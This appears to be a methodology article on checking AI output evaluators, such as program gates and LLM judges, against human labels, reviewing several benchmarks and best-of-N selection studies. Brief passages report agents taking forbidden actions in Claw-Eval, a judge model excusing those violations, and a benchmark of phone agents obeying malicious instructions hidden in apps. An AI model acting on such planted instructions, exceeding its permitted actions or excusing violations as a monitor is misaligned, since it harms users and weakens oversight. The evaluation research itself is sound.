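p(1 − p)(s − b)² / [p·√(s(1 − s)) + (1 − p)·√(b(1 − b))]²

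The evaluator saves labels only if this ratio is above 1. The last two rows use the invented error rates from the earlier comparison of a program and a judge:

| Evaluator | p | s | b | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The example with 200 outputs | 0.80 | 0.97 | 0.375 | 1.01 |
| Judge | 0.70 | 0.95 | 0.18 | 1.7 |
| Program | 0.70 | 0.98 | 0.01 | 12 |

The evaluator that agrees with a person 90% of the time saves almost no human labels, while an accurate program reduces the number needed to a twelfth. Real savings would be smaller, because the formula assumes unlimited automatic verdicts and ignores the work of finding acceptable and unacceptable examples to label.

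Choi and colleagues had eight models grade each other's answers to multiple-choice questions. Only 6 of the 56 pairs had a ratio above 1 on a text benchmark, meaning that using the grades would reduce the number of labels needed, and none did on a benchmark with images. Claude Sonnet 5 graded 84% of GPT-5.5's answers correctly, but the ratio was 0.25, so using its grades would take four times as many labels as ignoring them.

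Teams can also label more efficiently without a judge. Choi and colleagues grouped GPT-5.5's answers by the model's stated confidence and sampled from each group. With 200 labels, the typical error in the estimated accuracy was 2.5 percentage points when each group's share of the labels matched its size, and 4.6 when every group got the same number. Proportional sampling is therefore the better choice for estimating the overall rate, but estimating a gate's two error rates requires extra labels for the smaller group.

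### A protocol for a small team

The following plan takes about 600 to 700 human judgements. It assumes that the hybrid chooses between several drafts for each request.

1. **Settle the criteria on 30 outputs.** Two people grade them separately, discuss every difference and write down the rules. One participant in Shankar and colleagues' study wanted everyone to look at 20 outputs before choosing criteria, and 30 leaves some margin. These outputs stay out of the later steps.

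2. **Label 100 passed and 100 rejected outputs for compliance.** Each should come from a different request, and the person shouldn't see the gate's verdict. If 10 of the 100 in a group turn out to be wrong, the true rate is probably between 6% and 17%, which is precise enough to decide whether the gate needs repair. Even if none are wrong, the true rate could be as high as 3%. A second person should check every disagreement with the gate, because the first person may have miscounted. The results then need scaling to the real numbers of passes and rejections.

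3. **Have three people compare 100 pairs of survivors.** Both drafts in a pair should answer the same request, and ties are allowed. Three labels on about 100 items is the usual minimum for testing whether a judge can replace a person. If people hardly agree with each other, the team should rewrite the quality criteria before blaming the judge.

4. **Make all the changes now.** The labels from steps 2 and 3 can guide repairs to the checks, the prompt and the weights. After that, nothing changes until the test is over.

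5. **Run the hybrid and the judge alone on 200 new requests.** A person compares their choices only where they differ, without knowing which evaluator made which choice, and may answer that neither is usable. If they differ on 60 requests, the hybrid has to win at least 39 to rule out luck at the usual 5% level. If they differ on only five, the gate is making little difference on these requests. When the hybrid abstains, the person decides whether the judge's choice was usable.

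6. **Have a person choose from all the drafts on 50 of those requests.** Step 5 can't reveal a good draft that both evaluators passed over. Fifty requests won't measure this precisely, but they will show whether it happens often.

7. **Repeat step 2 after any change of model, prompt or check.** As the model that writes the drafts improves, a larger share of the gate's rejections will be mistakes, so the rejected outputs are the more urgent half to relabel.

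## Studies that compare hybrids with human labels

Published comparisons usually take only some of these measurements, so their figures for agreement with people can describe different parts of a hybrid.

### Adding rules to a judge

ComplexBench, a 2024 benchmark, provided the first clear test. Wen and colleagues split its 1,150 instructions into 5,306 yes-or-no questions. Some are answered by rules, after a language model copies out the relevant part of the response. GPT-4 answers the questions that rules can't.

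Wen and colleagues sampled 200 instructions and used responses from five models. People answered the same questions as the evaluator, which ran once with its rules and once with GPT-4 answering everything. In a cruder baseline, GPT-4 gave each response one score out of 10, and any score above 5 counted as a yes to every question. The table shows how often each method agreed with people:

| Questions | Single score | GPT-4 alone | GPT-4 with rules |
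|---|---|---|---|
| A rule can check (17%) | 62.02% | 82.02% | 95.36% |
| Open-ended (83%) | 77.83% | 86.28% | 86.28% |
| All | 75.18% | 85.56% | 87.82% |

On the questions they could check, the rules removed about three quarters of the disagreements with people. But overall agreement rose by only 2.3 points, because those questions were a small part of the total. In general,

overall gain = share of checkable questions × (rules' agreement − judge's agreement)

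which here is 0.17 × 13.3, or 2.3 points. Perfect rules would have raised the total to only 88.6%, a gain of 3.1 points. GPT-4 could have achieved the same gain without any rules by improving 3.7 points on the open-ended questions.

The 17% applies to this set of instructions and would be different for another product. In the mug request, two of the three requirements are checkable, so the same 13-point improvement on those would raise overall agreement by about nine points. Small gains per question also add up within a response, because ComplexBench has an average of 4.6 questions per instruction. If errors were independent, the share of responses where the evaluator agrees with people on every question would rise from 49% to 55%.

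The rules' answers still differed from people's on 4.6% of the questions the rules checked. The model may have copied out the wrong passage, or the rule may have been wrong. In one of the paper's examples, the Chinese question asks whether a text has at most 200 characters, but the rule tests for fewer than 200, so it would reject a text of exactly 200.

The annotators labelled both met and unmet requirements, but the paper combines false passes and false rejections into one agreement figure. By the benchmark's own scoring, the models it tested met 55% to 80% of the requirements, so a judge that always answered yes would agree with the annotators about that often. The judge was also a November 2023 version of GPT-4, and a current one would probably leave fewer errors for the rules to correct.

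People also compared 500 pairs of responses, with ties allowed. The full method agreed with them on 61.4% of pairs, compared with 51.2% for the single score. Part of this gain came from how the method combines its answers. For example, if an instruction says to do one thing for a painting with animals and another for a painting without them, a response that follows the wrong branch fails every question about the right one. Without this step, the method agreed with people on 57.4% of pairs, or 20 fewer pairs. The paper doesn't report pairwise agreement without the rules, so it doesn't show how much the rules helped to identify the better response.

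### Fewer false passes, more false rejections

BADGER, which Serrao and colleagues developed at the analytics firm Merkle, grades AI agents that answer business questions from a database. The agent writes a database query, and BADGER compares the resulting table with one from an expert's query. A program that requires identical tables would reject a correct answer if its column were called "revenue" instead of "total_revenue", so BADGER uses a language model to match the columns before a program compares the cells. The model also picks out the columns that identify each row and suggests a tolerance for rounding.

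The program will still accept wrong figures if the model suggests too generous a tolerance. Also, when no column reliably identifies the rows, the published algorithm pairs each row with its best match and averages over the matched pairs only, so an answer with five correct rows out of ten would score 100%.

Three senior data specialists at Merkle marked 150 answers as right or wrong. They labelled every answer regardless of BADGER's verdict, so the test can measure both kinds of error. The published rates imply that the majority accepted 92 answers and rejected 58, and that the evaluators made the following errors:

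| Evaluator | Right answers rejected (of 92) | Wrong answers passed (of 58) | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| BADGER's hybrid | 17 | 4 | 0.717 |
| BADGER's judge alone | 1 | 24 | 0.621 |
| BIRD, adapted | 42 | 6 | 0.395 |
| Dr. Spider, adapted | 2 | 45 | 0.235 |
| Spider 2.0, adapted | 68 | 0 | 0.214 |

The judge in the second row is the same language model that matches the columns. It also scores each answer, but the hybrid doesn't use that score. The hybrid made 21 errors and the judge made 25, so the hybrid's lead in kappa comes from a net difference of only four answers and isn't statistically significant (p = 0.245).

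The types of error differ much more. The hybrid passed 20 fewer wrong answers and rejected 16 more right ones, and neither difference is plausibly due to chance. On these counts, the hybrid is the better choice unless a false rejection is more than 1.25 times as bad as a false pass. However, the judge gives a score, and a stricter pass mark might shift its errors in the same direction, so comparing each evaluator at a single pass mark can't show whether the hybrid is more accurate or only stricter.

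The other rows show earlier methods for grading database queries. The six that Serrao and colleagues tested had kappas between 0.214 and 0.395, far below BADGER's. The best of the six, BIRD, compares tables by program and rejected 42 of the 92 correct answers. Having a model match the columns first therefore seems to prevent many of the program's false rejections. In ComplexBench, by contrast, programs corrected the errors of a model judge.

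The comparison with outside methods is less reliable than the one with BADGER's own judge. Serrao and colleagues adapted all six methods to work on stored tables and changed two of them substantially. They left out FLEX, an LLM judge with a published kappa of 0.87 on academic databases, because it would have needed considerable adaptation. Merkle's staff built BADGER, nominated the queries and labelled the answers. The data comes from clients and isn't public, so outsiders can't repeat the test.

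### Checking what only the hybrid rejected

People can also settle the cases on which a hybrid and a judge disagree. In *Claw-Eval*, Ye, Liu and colleagues (2026) did this for a benchmark of 300 tasks for AI agents. Programs check for forbidden actions, and a single forbidden action sets the score for the whole task to zero. In one task, the agent is told to notify "Manager Zhang", but the contact list has three people named Zhang. An agent that emails one of them without asking gets zero.

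The hybrid found 27 safety violations and 118 robustness problems, which are failures to recover when a tool returns an error, in more than 2,000 runs by five models. Gemini 3 Flash also judged the same runs. It received the full transcript, including every tool call, and the source code of the grading programs, but not the server logs or the final state of the files. It missed 12 of the safety violations (44%) and 15 of the robustness problems (13%).

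Adding the server logs didn't help. The judge missed the same 12 violations and raised two false alarms. It was given both the rule and the evidence but didn't reliably apply the rule to the evidence, and its explanations sometimes excused the agent's actions. This supports running the rule as a program, although Gemini 3 Flash is a small, fast model and a stronger one might do better.

Two doctoral students then reviewed all 27 cases that only the hybrid had flagged, without knowing which evaluator had flagged them. They also reviewed 100 cases on which the evaluators agreed:

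| Cases | Number | People agreed with the hybrid | People agreed with the judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety, only the hybrid flagged | 12 | 12 | 0 |
| Robustness, only the hybrid flagged | 15 | 13 | 1 |
| Both flagged | 50 | 47 | 47 |
| Neither flagged | 50 | 48 | 48 |

The two verdicts in the second row are opposites, so people had to agree with one of them in every case, but one case is unaccounted for. Apart from that case, the hybrid was nearly always right when it rejected an output that the judge had passed. This is direct evidence about rejected outputs, which many validation studies never label.

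The agreement on safety is to be expected, because the reviewers and the program both judged violations by the task's own rules. The reviewers' verdicts show that the program applied those rules correctly, but not that users would consider every forbidden action unacceptable. The 12 cases also came from only six families of tasks, so they provide less evidence than 12 unrelated cases would. Even if the cases were independent, the 95% interval for the judge's miss rate would run from about 28% to 63%.

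The review also didn't cover any runs that the judge may have flagged but the hybrid passed. Among 50 cases that neither evaluator had flagged, people found a problem in two. If 4% of all such runs had an undetected problem, there would be about 75 of them, roughly half as many as the hybrid found. That estimate is very uncertain, because it is based on only two cases and the researchers matched the sample to the flagged cases instead of drawing it at random. The judge missed 44% of the violations that the hybrid found, but it could have missed a higher share of all violations.

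### Ranking drafts that have already passed

The travel experts in Qu and colleagues' study saw only plans that had passed TripScore's gate, so their choices test the quality score but not the gate. The quality score itself combines program measurements with a language model's ratings.

Three language models wrote itineraries for 3,000 requests, and 1,468 pairs remained after the gate removed the failures. Qu and colleagues recruited 203 professional travel planners with at least two years' experience and assigned them destinations they knew. Three experts judged each pair and could also answer that neither itinerary was good enough. The researchers then tried many combinations of 13 weights and kept the one that agreed best with the majority choices. Among the general qualities, a well-paced schedule and attractions close together got the largest weights, and famous landmarks got the smallest.

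The table compares this score with two kinds of judge. One kind sees both itineraries and picks the better one. The other scores each itinerary separately, and its ties count as half right in the table. The half-credit figures are calculated from the accuracies that Qu and colleagues report with and without ties.

| Model | Judge comparing pairs | Judge scoring separately | TripScore |
|---|---|---|---|
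| GPT-5.4 | 54.5% | 55.9% | 56.5% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 54.5% | 54.3% | 57.8% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 58.2% | 59.1% | 60.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 60.1% | 59.4% | 61.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 57.8% | 58.4% | not tested |

TripScore did better than both judges with every model tested, but by only 0.6 to 3.5 points. The paper's main figure is 60.29% with Gemini 3 Flash, against 60.09% for the best pairwise judge, which used Gemini 3.1 Pro. The Claude judge that scores separately reaches 62.04% if ties are excluded, but it tied on about 30% of pairs.

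These differences are also small in absolute numbers. The 95% confidence interval for TripScore's accuracy runs from 53.4% to 66.7%. Qu and colleagues say they calculated it from all 1,468 pairs, but a sample of that size would give an interval of about 58% to 63%. The wider interval fits a test of about 210 pairs. The accuracies of the judges comparing pairs also suggest this size, because all five correspond to whole numbers of pairs out of 213. If the test used about 213 pairs, the difference between 60.29% and 60.09% is less than one pair, and the lead with Gemini 3.1 Pro is two or three pairs.

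TripScore learned its weights from the experts' choices, an advantage the judges lacked, so some of its lead may come from those labels rather than from the programs. A standard statistical model fitted to the same inputs agreed with the experts on only 58.2% of pairs, less than the best judge. The method of choosing the weights therefore mattered about as much as the choice between a hybrid and a judge.

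To estimate the ceiling that the experts' disagreements set, Qu and colleagues assume that each pair has a true answer among the three options. Each expert gives it with probability r and otherwise picks one of the other two at random. Two experts then agree with probability

r² + (1 − r)²/2

The human annotators agreed with each other 71.7% of the time. From this, the researchers estimate that an annotator finds the true answer 83.9% of the time (r = 0.839). By the same reasoning, the researchers estimate that TripScore finds the true answer 68.9% of the time, which is 82.1% of the human ceiling.

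This makes TripScore look better than it is, for two reasons. First, the formula treats 60.29% as agreement with one expert, when it is agreement with a majority of three. Under the same assumptions, that majority would be right about 96% of the time, which leaves much less noise to correct for. TripScore's own rate would then be about 62%, or roughly 74% of the ceiling. Second, the formula doesn't correct for chance agreement. An evaluator that tossed a coin would agree with the experts on half the pairs, and the published formula would give it 66% of the ceiling.

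TripScore's main practical advantage is that it scores each itinerary once, instead of comparing pairs, and rarely produces ties. An evaluator with the same accuracy and fewer judge calls is useful even if the study doesn't show that it ranks itineraries better.

Qu and colleagues also removed parts of the score and compared the resulting rankings of planning systems with the ranking from the full TripScore. They used Kendall's tau, which is 1 for the same order, −1 for the reverse order and about 0 for unrelated orders. With only the programs' scores, tau was 0.85 for simple requests and −0.07 for free-form ones. With only the language model's scores, it was 0.60 and 0.88. The ranking for free-form requests therefore depends almost entirely on the language model's scores. Because the comparison is with the full TripScore, it doesn't show which version of the score people would prefer.

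### Studies that check only the judge

In the benchmark by Purpura and colleagues, the human labels cover only the constraints that the judge, GPT-4o-mini, checks. Programs check the other constraints and return a score between 0 and 1, where a score of at least 0.5 counts as a pass. If a program returns the share of sentences within the word limit, a response could break the limit in half of its sentences and still pass, though a reader might well say it failed.

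The judge probably passed many responses that the experts rejected. Its agreement with the two experts was 0.82 and 0.83, while their agreement with each other was 0.94. Across the seven models in the benchmark, the judge passed about 94% of responses on the constraints it checked. If it passed the same share of the 250 responses in the human study, and 0.82 is a simple rate of agreement, then it rejected only about 6% of them but disagreed with the first expert on 18%. At least two thirds of those disagreements would then be responses that the judge passed and the expert rejected.

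*MobileWorldSafety* (2026), which tests whether phone agents obey malicious instructions hidden in apps, also uses programs first. The programs check the phone's state after each run, and an LLM judge decides the runs they can't settle. An expert relabelled all 76 such runs for two agents and agreed with the judge on 70 (92.1%). Most of the disagreements were about whether the agent had read the hidden instruction. This is good evidence for the judge on difficult cases, but the expert didn't label the runs that the programs settled.

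*HealthAdminBench* (2026), a benchmark of administrative tasks in healthcare, compared human reviews with the judgements of GPT-5.4 on 30 subtasks that the model had passed and 30 that it had failed, so the sample includes enough rejections to test. People agreed with the judge in 112 of 120 reviews (93.3%), the same rate at which they agreed with each other. But this rate combines the two groups, so it doesn't show how often the judge wrongly passed or wrongly failed a subtask.

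Ye and colleagues found similar agreement. Their judges' scores exactly matched people's on 95% of 300 randomly chosen criteria. They also had people review the criteria, which the other studies here did not report doing. Across 180 tasks, reviewers found that the criteria measured the intended ability in 94.4% and covered the main conditions for success in 96.1%. A hybrid could apply every criterion correctly and still fail this kind of review, for example if the mug shop forgot to include a criterion for the price.

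### How large the gain is, and where it occurs

Four of these studies compare a hybrid directly with a judge that does the whole job:

| Study | Overall agreement: judge alone, then hybrid | Failures missed: judge alone, then hybrid |
|---|---|---|
| Wen and colleagues | 85.6%, 87.8% | not separated |
| Serrao and colleagues | 83.3%, 86.0% | 24 of 58, 4 of 58 |
| Qu and colleagues, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 60.1%, 61.2% | both drafts had passed |
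| Ye and colleagues, safety only | not reported | 12 of 27, none of 27 |

The three overall gains are between one and three points, and two of them are too small to distinguish from chance. The hybrids missed far fewer failures, but the 27 safety violations include, by definition, only those the hybrid had found.

Both results can be true because overall agreement combines different kinds of cases. In Serrao and colleagues' test, catching 20 more wrong answers raised agreement by 13.3 percentage points, but rejecting 16 more correct ones lowered it by 10.7. In Ye and colleagues' test, safety violations occurred in only about 1% of runs, so the judge could miss 44% of them and lose less than one point of overall accuracy.

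Programs helped most on requirements they could check exactly, such as a length limit or a forbidden action. Among itineraries that had already passed the rule-based checks, adding program measurements to the judge's score made little difference. A team whose drafts often break hard constraints could therefore gain much more than three points.

None of the four studies had people choose from a whole set of drafts for one request, so their results don't measure how often a hybrid would return a better draft than a judge alone.

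## Experiments on choosing the best of several candidates

Best-of-N selection means generating N candidates and returning the one an evaluator ranks highest. Experiments on it can show whether a hybrid evaluator picks a better candidate than a language-model judge alone. Researchers generate the candidates once and give every evaluator the same set, so differences in the results come from the evaluators.

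### One method on four kinds of task

Ramesh and Huang ran the most detailed of these experiments, on four benchmarks with three gates each:

| Task | Tasks | Candidates per task | Gates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secure code (CWEval) | 25 | 8 | The program parses, imports and runs once on sample input |
| Robot plans (LIBERO) | 15 | 12 | The format is valid, the objects exist, and the arm can reach them |
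| Competitive programming (LiveCodeBench) | 150 | 8 | The same as for secure code |
| Question answering (HotpotQA) | 50 | 8 | The answer isn't empty or a refusal, its cited documents exist, and it fits the type of question |

These gates reject only candidates that are clearly unusable. Each remaining candidate gets a score that combines program measurements with ratings from language models. For secure code, the measurements include functional test results, security test results, a code scanner's warnings and the program's complexity. Three language models provide the ratings. The final grade is the share of functional tests passed multiplied by the share of security tests passed, so a program that works but fails every security test gets zero.

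Eleven open models wrote the candidates, in 14 combinations of model and benchmark. The table is sorted by how well the first candidate did with no selection at all:

| Task | Model | First candidate | Full method | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competitive programming | Codestral-22B | 0.380 | 0.587 | +0.207 |
| Competitive programming | Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | 0.481 | 0.656 | +0.175 |
| Secure code | DeepSeek-Coder-33B | 0.529 | 0.639 | +0.110 |
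| Question answering | gpt-oss-20B | 0.58 | 0.79 | +0.21 |
| Secure code | Qwen3-Coder-30B | 0.630 | 0.750 | +0.120 |
| Secure code | Codestral-22B | 0.662 | 0.757 | +0.095 |
| Question answering | Phi-4 | 0.735 | 0.713 | −0.022 |
| Secure code | Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | 0.762 | 0.775 | +0.013 |
| Robot plans | Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 0.80 | 0.87 | +0.07 |
| Robot plans | Pixtral-12B | 0.80 | 0.73 | −0.07 |
| Question answering | Gemma-4-26B | 0.80 | 0.82 | +0.02 |
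| Question answering | Qwen3-32B | 0.80 | 0.83 | +0.03 |
| Robot plans | InternVL3-38B | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0 |
| Robot plans | Gemma-4-26B | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0 |

The method helped most where the first candidate was weak. Part of this pattern is due to chance, because the first candidate is a random draw. A model whose first candidates happened to be weak gets both a low baseline and a large gain. The average of all the candidates would have been a steadier baseline.

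The gains in competitive programming are about 26 and 31 problems out of 150, too many to be due to luck. On the robot plans, each change in the table is a difference of one scene.

Taking the first candidate is also a weaker baseline than letting a judge choose. Ramesh and Huang tested a judge alone, without gates or program measurements, but they report little about it. On secure code, the full method beat the judge alone for three of the four models, but the paper doesn't give the margins. In question answering with Qwen3-32B, the judge alone did slightly better than the full method, 0.84 to 0.83.

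Another simple selector picks the candidate to which the generating model gave the highest probability. On secure code, this did worse than picking a surviving candidate at random for all four models, but in question answering it was the best method for Phi-4 and Gemma-4. A team therefore can't rely on it without testing it on the intended task.

### Measurements that overlap with the final grade

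The comparison with a judge gives the hybrid an advantage, because the hybrid's ranking stage had access to much of the final grade. For secure code, the score includes the results of the benchmark's functional and security tests, and the final grade is the product of those two results, so a selector that used only that product would always find the best candidate. For robot plans, the simulator that determines whether a plan succeeds also supplies one of the measurements. In question answering, two measurements use the benchmark's reference answers or its list of supporting documents. In competitive programming, both the score and the final grade use public tests, though the paper doesn't specify whether they are the same ones.

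A company choosing between programs usually has no such answer key, so these gains are closer to an upper limit than to what it should expect. The overlap does no harm for a word limit, because the requirement and the check are the same thing, and the mug shop can count the words before it prints the label.

Three of the four benchmarks also use programs to assign the final grade, which gives program measurements an advantage over a judge's opinion. The fourth, question answering, uses a language model to grade whether the answer is correct and supported. None of the four grades writing quality.

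Ramesh and Huang attribute the gains to both the hard checks and the comparison of candidates. Their experiments don't separate the two, because no version ranks candidates by the full score without the hard checks. The checks may have added little in the programming tasks. A program that can't be imported passes no tests, so the ranking would probably have put it last anyway.

The few published results for the gates alone are poor. On the robot plans from Qwen2.5-VL, a candidate picked at random from those that passed the gates scored 0.73, while the first candidate scored 0.80. On the answers from Qwen3-32B, the scores were 0.77 and 0.80 respectively. Removing only bad candidates can't make a random pick worse on average, so either these differences are due to chance or the gates rejected good candidates.

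### Why the weights made no difference

The most elaborate part of the design, having a language model choose weights between 0.5 and 2 for each task, brought no clear benefit. Equal weights did better for three of the four models on secure code and for two of the four in question answering, where the other two tied. Equal and chosen weights gave identical results on the robot plans. In competitive programming, the chosen weights led by 0.013 and 0.019, or two to three problems in 150. Weights fitted to the correct outcomes beat the chosen ones by an average of 0.021 on secure code and 0.018 in question answering.

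Ramesh and Huang's explanation is that once the gates have removed the broken candidates, the remaining candidates' scores are so similar that changing the weights rarely changes the winner.

Similar scores can't be the whole explanation, though. Take two invented drafts, scored for clarity and tone. Because the method in effect multiplies the scores, doubling a weight squares that score:

| Draft | Clarity | Tone | Equal weights | Clarity counts double |
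|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 0.90 | 0.88 | 0.7920 | 0.713 |
| Q | 0.89 | 0.89 | 0.7921 | 0.705 |

The scores are almost identical, yet doubling the weight on clarity changes the winner from Q to P. This can happen only when each draft is better than the other on at least one criterion. Changing the weights has no effect if one draft is at least as good on every criterion or if the drafts tie exactly, and a change of winner doesn't affect the final grade if the two drafts are equally good. All three cases are plausible for short programs, since many survivors pass every test and get the same rating from the judge. The paper doesn't report the spread of scores or how often survivors tied, so we can't tell which case occurred.

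Every version in the comparison included the judge's ratings, so this negative result is only about how to weight them. The fitted weights are more direct evidence of how useful the judges are. On secure code, the fit gave the language models' ratings almost no weight or a negative weight. But the fit could also use the test results that determined the final grade, and no judge can add much to those.

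In competitive programming, adding criteria beyond test results slightly lowered scores. Ranking the surviving candidates by the share of available tests they passed scored 0.676 with Qwen2.5-Coder and 0.601 with Codestral. The full method, which added two measures of code structure and a judge's rating for code quality, scored 0.656 and 0.587. It could choose a tidier program over one that passed more tests. The differences amount to only two or three problems, but the full method scored lower on easy, medium and hard problems alike.

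An obvious remedy is to rank candidates by test results and use the judge only to break ties (a lexicographic rule). Ramesh and Huang didn't try this.

Selecting on a criterion can also lead to a worse choice. In an early robot experiment, smoother plans were less safe because the controller had less time to settle between movements. Teams should check each measurement against the outcome they care about before adding it to a score.

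### When ranking the survivors does help

The second stage helped more in other experiments. *Adaptive Test-Time Compute Allocation via Learned Heuristics over Categorical Structure* (2026) tested a system that solves mathematics problems by proposing steps and checking them. Removing invalid steps raised accuracy from 45.0% to 47.6%, and ranking the remaining steps raised it to 51.8%. A structural formula ranked the steps, so the result shows that their order can matter but not that a language-model judge would order them well.

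*R2E-Gym* (2025) provides a closer comparison, in software repair. An agent made up to 26 attempts at each problem in SWE-bench Verified, and at least one attempt was correct for 64.4% of the problems. Choosing an attempt by software tests solved 43.7% of the problems, and choosing by a trained model's score solved 42.8%. Both methods missed about a third of the problems they could have solved, but for different reasons. The tests often couldn't distinguish between attempts, and a few of them passed wrong repairs and failed right ones. The model relied partly on the agent's record of its work, and its result fell to 37.6% when it saw only the finished code.

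Tests and model scores have different weaknesses, so combining them should select better repairs than using either alone. *SWE-RM* (2025) reports that both R2E-Gym and a later system improved by doing this. It also notes that a model's score can usually rank two repairs that pass the same number of tests, which the tests themselves can't do. However, these models were trained to score repairs, and a general language model with a grading prompt might do worse.

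### What abstaining costs and hides

Ramesh and Huang gave each abstention a zero for functionality but counted it as fully safe. With Qwen3-Coder, their method abstained on 4 of the 25 secure-code tasks.

This convention inflates the safety figures. With Qwen3-Coder, safety rose from 0.66 to 0.94, the largest safety gain in the study. That gain is equivalent to seven tasks, but the method may have returned no program on up to four of them. The combined grade avoids this problem because it counts an abstention as zero. That grade was 0.750 across all 25 tasks and about 0.89 on the 21 tasks that the method answered.

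The security measurements may have contributed little. When Ramesh and Huang removed the safety term from their method's score, the combined grade on secure code stayed the same for all four models. According to the published formula, that term contains every security measurement, including security test results.

The version without the safety term also helps settle the earlier doubt about that term's sign in the printed formula. In one robot scene, the method chose a plan that used a non-fragile object with the term and a different plan without it. The software therefore seems to have used the correct sign, and the error is probably only in the printed formula.

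The round of revision that cut Qwen3-Coder's abstentions from four to one also raised the combined grade from 0.750 to 0.850. This gain was nearly as large as the one from selecting among candidates instead of taking the first, and it came entirely from the three tasks that no longer ended in abstention. On the one task still unanswered, the revised program was correct, but the gate rejected it because the sandbox it ran in blocked a file operation that the benchmark allows.

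### Letting a judge overrule the majority

Zhang, Goel and Ahmad (2026), in *When the Judge Should Not Decide*, kept the candidates and the judge the same and changed how much power the judge had. Their questions have short answers, so a program can find the most common one among the candidates. This majority answer is a strong baseline that needs no judge.

For questions about a set of documents, the judge may overrule the majority only if its preferred answer has a "certificate", which means that the answer appears word for word in the documents. The rule has four steps:

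1. If the majority answer appears in the documents, return it.
2. If it doesn't but the judge's preferred answer does, return the judge's answer.
3. If neither appears, use an answer that a separate model call has worked out, provided that this one appears.
4. If none of the three appears, return the majority answer.

In one of the paper's examples, the question is to name the capital of the country that hosted the 2022 World Cup. One candidate answer is fluent and correctly identifies Qatar, but gives its capital as Dubai. If the majority answer is "Doha" and the documents mention Doha, the judge can't replace it with "Dubai", even if it rates that candidate higher.

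The certificate is a crude check because it tests only whether the words are present, not whether they answer the question. If the majority answer were "Doha, Qatar" and the documents never used that exact phrase, a passing mention of Dubai would let the wrong answer through. Answers of "yes" or "no" are also hard to check this way. If the software accepts any matching run of letters, "no" passes whenever a document contains "north".

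The candidates came from a model with 3 billion parameters and the judge had 7 billion, both very small by current standards. These are the numbers of correct answers, calculated from the published percentages:

| Method | Arithmetic (500) | Document questions (300) | Final document test (30) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First candidate | 277 (55.4%) | 46 (15.3%) | 4 (13.3%) |
| Majority answer | 279 (55.8%) | 46 (15.3%) | 6 (20.0%) |
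| Judge decides | 284 (56.8%) | 47 (15.7%) | 3 (10.0%) |
| Restricted rule | 291 (58.2%) | 52 (17.3%) | 8 (26.7%) |

For arithmetic, a model call works out its own answer, and the rule returns that answer whenever a program can read it. Otherwise the rule returns the majority answer, so the judge's preference plays no part. The arithmetic column therefore compares choosing an answer with solving the problem again, and doesn't test the four steps. *Selecting or Solving?* (2026), a study of questions about videos, similarly found cases in which the checking model did better by answering the question itself. This also took less computation, because the model didn't have to read the candidates.

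The arithmetic lead over the judge is seven questions, which could easily be chance (p = 0.14). The software skipped the 352 of 500 questions on which all four candidates agreed, so only the other 148 could produce a difference.

The lead over the majority answer is clearer (p = 0.036). That p-value corresponds to 20 questions gained and 8 lost, so the rule must have replaced a correct majority answer with a wrong one eight times. Zhang, Goel and Ahmad report no such replacements, but they base this on an audit of the 30 questions in the last column.

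The 300 document questions are the best test of the restricted rule. It corrected six of the majority's wrong answers and lost none of its correct ones (p = 0.031), and it corrected five of the judge's wrong answers, again with no losses (p = 0.0625). The gains are consistent but small. They also don't isolate the effect of restricting the judge, because the third step adds a new answer that the other methods didn't have. In the audit of 30 questions, the rule replaced the majority's answer eight times, four times with the judge's answer and four times with a new one. Two of these changes produced a correct answer, and the other six replaced one wrong answer with another.

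The paper gives most prominence to the last column, where the unrestricted judge fell 10 percentage points, or three questions, below the majority answer. Even if the judge replaced three right answers with wrong ones and corrected none, a difference at least that large would occur by chance a quarter of the time. On the 300 questions, the same judge was one question ahead of the majority. The results therefore don't establish that the judge does harm, but they suggest that this small judge was hardly worth using, since it added only five correct answers in 500 and one in 300.

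The restricted rule is also slower. In the 30-question test, the judge's call took 1.8 seconds per question, and working out the extra answer took another 2.9 seconds.

A shop choosing a mug description can't use this rule as it stands, because no two drafts are identical and so there is no majority. It could instead keep one approved description as the default and let the judge replace it only with a draft that passes every check.

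### The same idea as a training reward

Before building this rule, Zhang, Goel and Ahmad tried to put a similar constraint into a training reward, but it failed. They scored each step of the model's reasoning on seven scales from 0 to 1. One measured whether the step followed logically from the earlier ones, and another whether the documents supported it. If both of these scores were at least 0.5, the step's reward was a weighted average of all seven. Otherwise, it was the lower of those two scores.

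Including the seven scores in the reward did not improve accuracy on new questions compared to training without them. In a further test on 100 questions, the model trained with the full reward answered 19% correctly, and the model trained with the ordinary reward answered 18% correctly. Versions that left out one of the seven scores got between 18% and 20%.

Zhang, Goel and Ahmad conclude that the constraint stops working once it becomes part of a single number. That may be right, but their formula was also a poor gate. Suppose a step scores 0.5 for both logic and support, and 0.3 on the other five scales. It passes, and with the published weights its reward is

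0.4 × 0.5 + 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.38

A step that scores 0.49 for logic and 1 for support fails but still gets a reward of 0.49. A failing step can therefore get a higher reward than a passing one, which a proper gate would prevent.

The step scores were also a small part of the total reward. A correct final answer earned 3 points and the right format 0.5, while the average step score could add at most 1. The training runs were small too, so they could easily have missed a real benefit. The main one used a single random seed and compared only two answers per question, and the further test ran for 30 training steps.

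### Choosing between pieces of writing

The quality stage matters most when drafts differ in style, so tests with short answers or programs are unlikely to show much of the judge's value. In addition to their training experiments, Liu and Wang used ReVeR to choose between responses. The other studies of open-ended text described here tested the quality stage without a gate for hard constraints.

Chakrabarty, Laban and Wu (2025), in *AI-Slop to AI-Polish?*, had professional writers evaluate the chosen text. They started with 100 drafts by language models, covering fiction, non-fiction and product marketing. A model then produced 20 edited versions of each draft, and a scoring model trained on expert edits chose the best. Nine writers ranked three texts for each draft without a hard constraint to consider:

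| Text | Average rank (1 is best) |
|---|---|
| Edited version with the highest score | 1.58 |
| Random edited version | 2.09 |
| Original draft | 2.26 |

Editing alone improved the average rank by 0.17, and choosing the best edit improved it by another 0.51. The random edits came only from versions that scored at least as well as the original, so the comparison probably understates the value of selection. These gains are good evidence that a quality score can be used to find text that experienced writers prefer, including in marketing.

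When two texts scored within half a point of each other on the ten-point scale, an individual writer preferred the higher-scoring one only 55% of the time. When the scores were more than three points apart, this rose to 80%. If a gate leaves only two or three similar drafts, choosing by quality score may therefore be little better than choosing at random.

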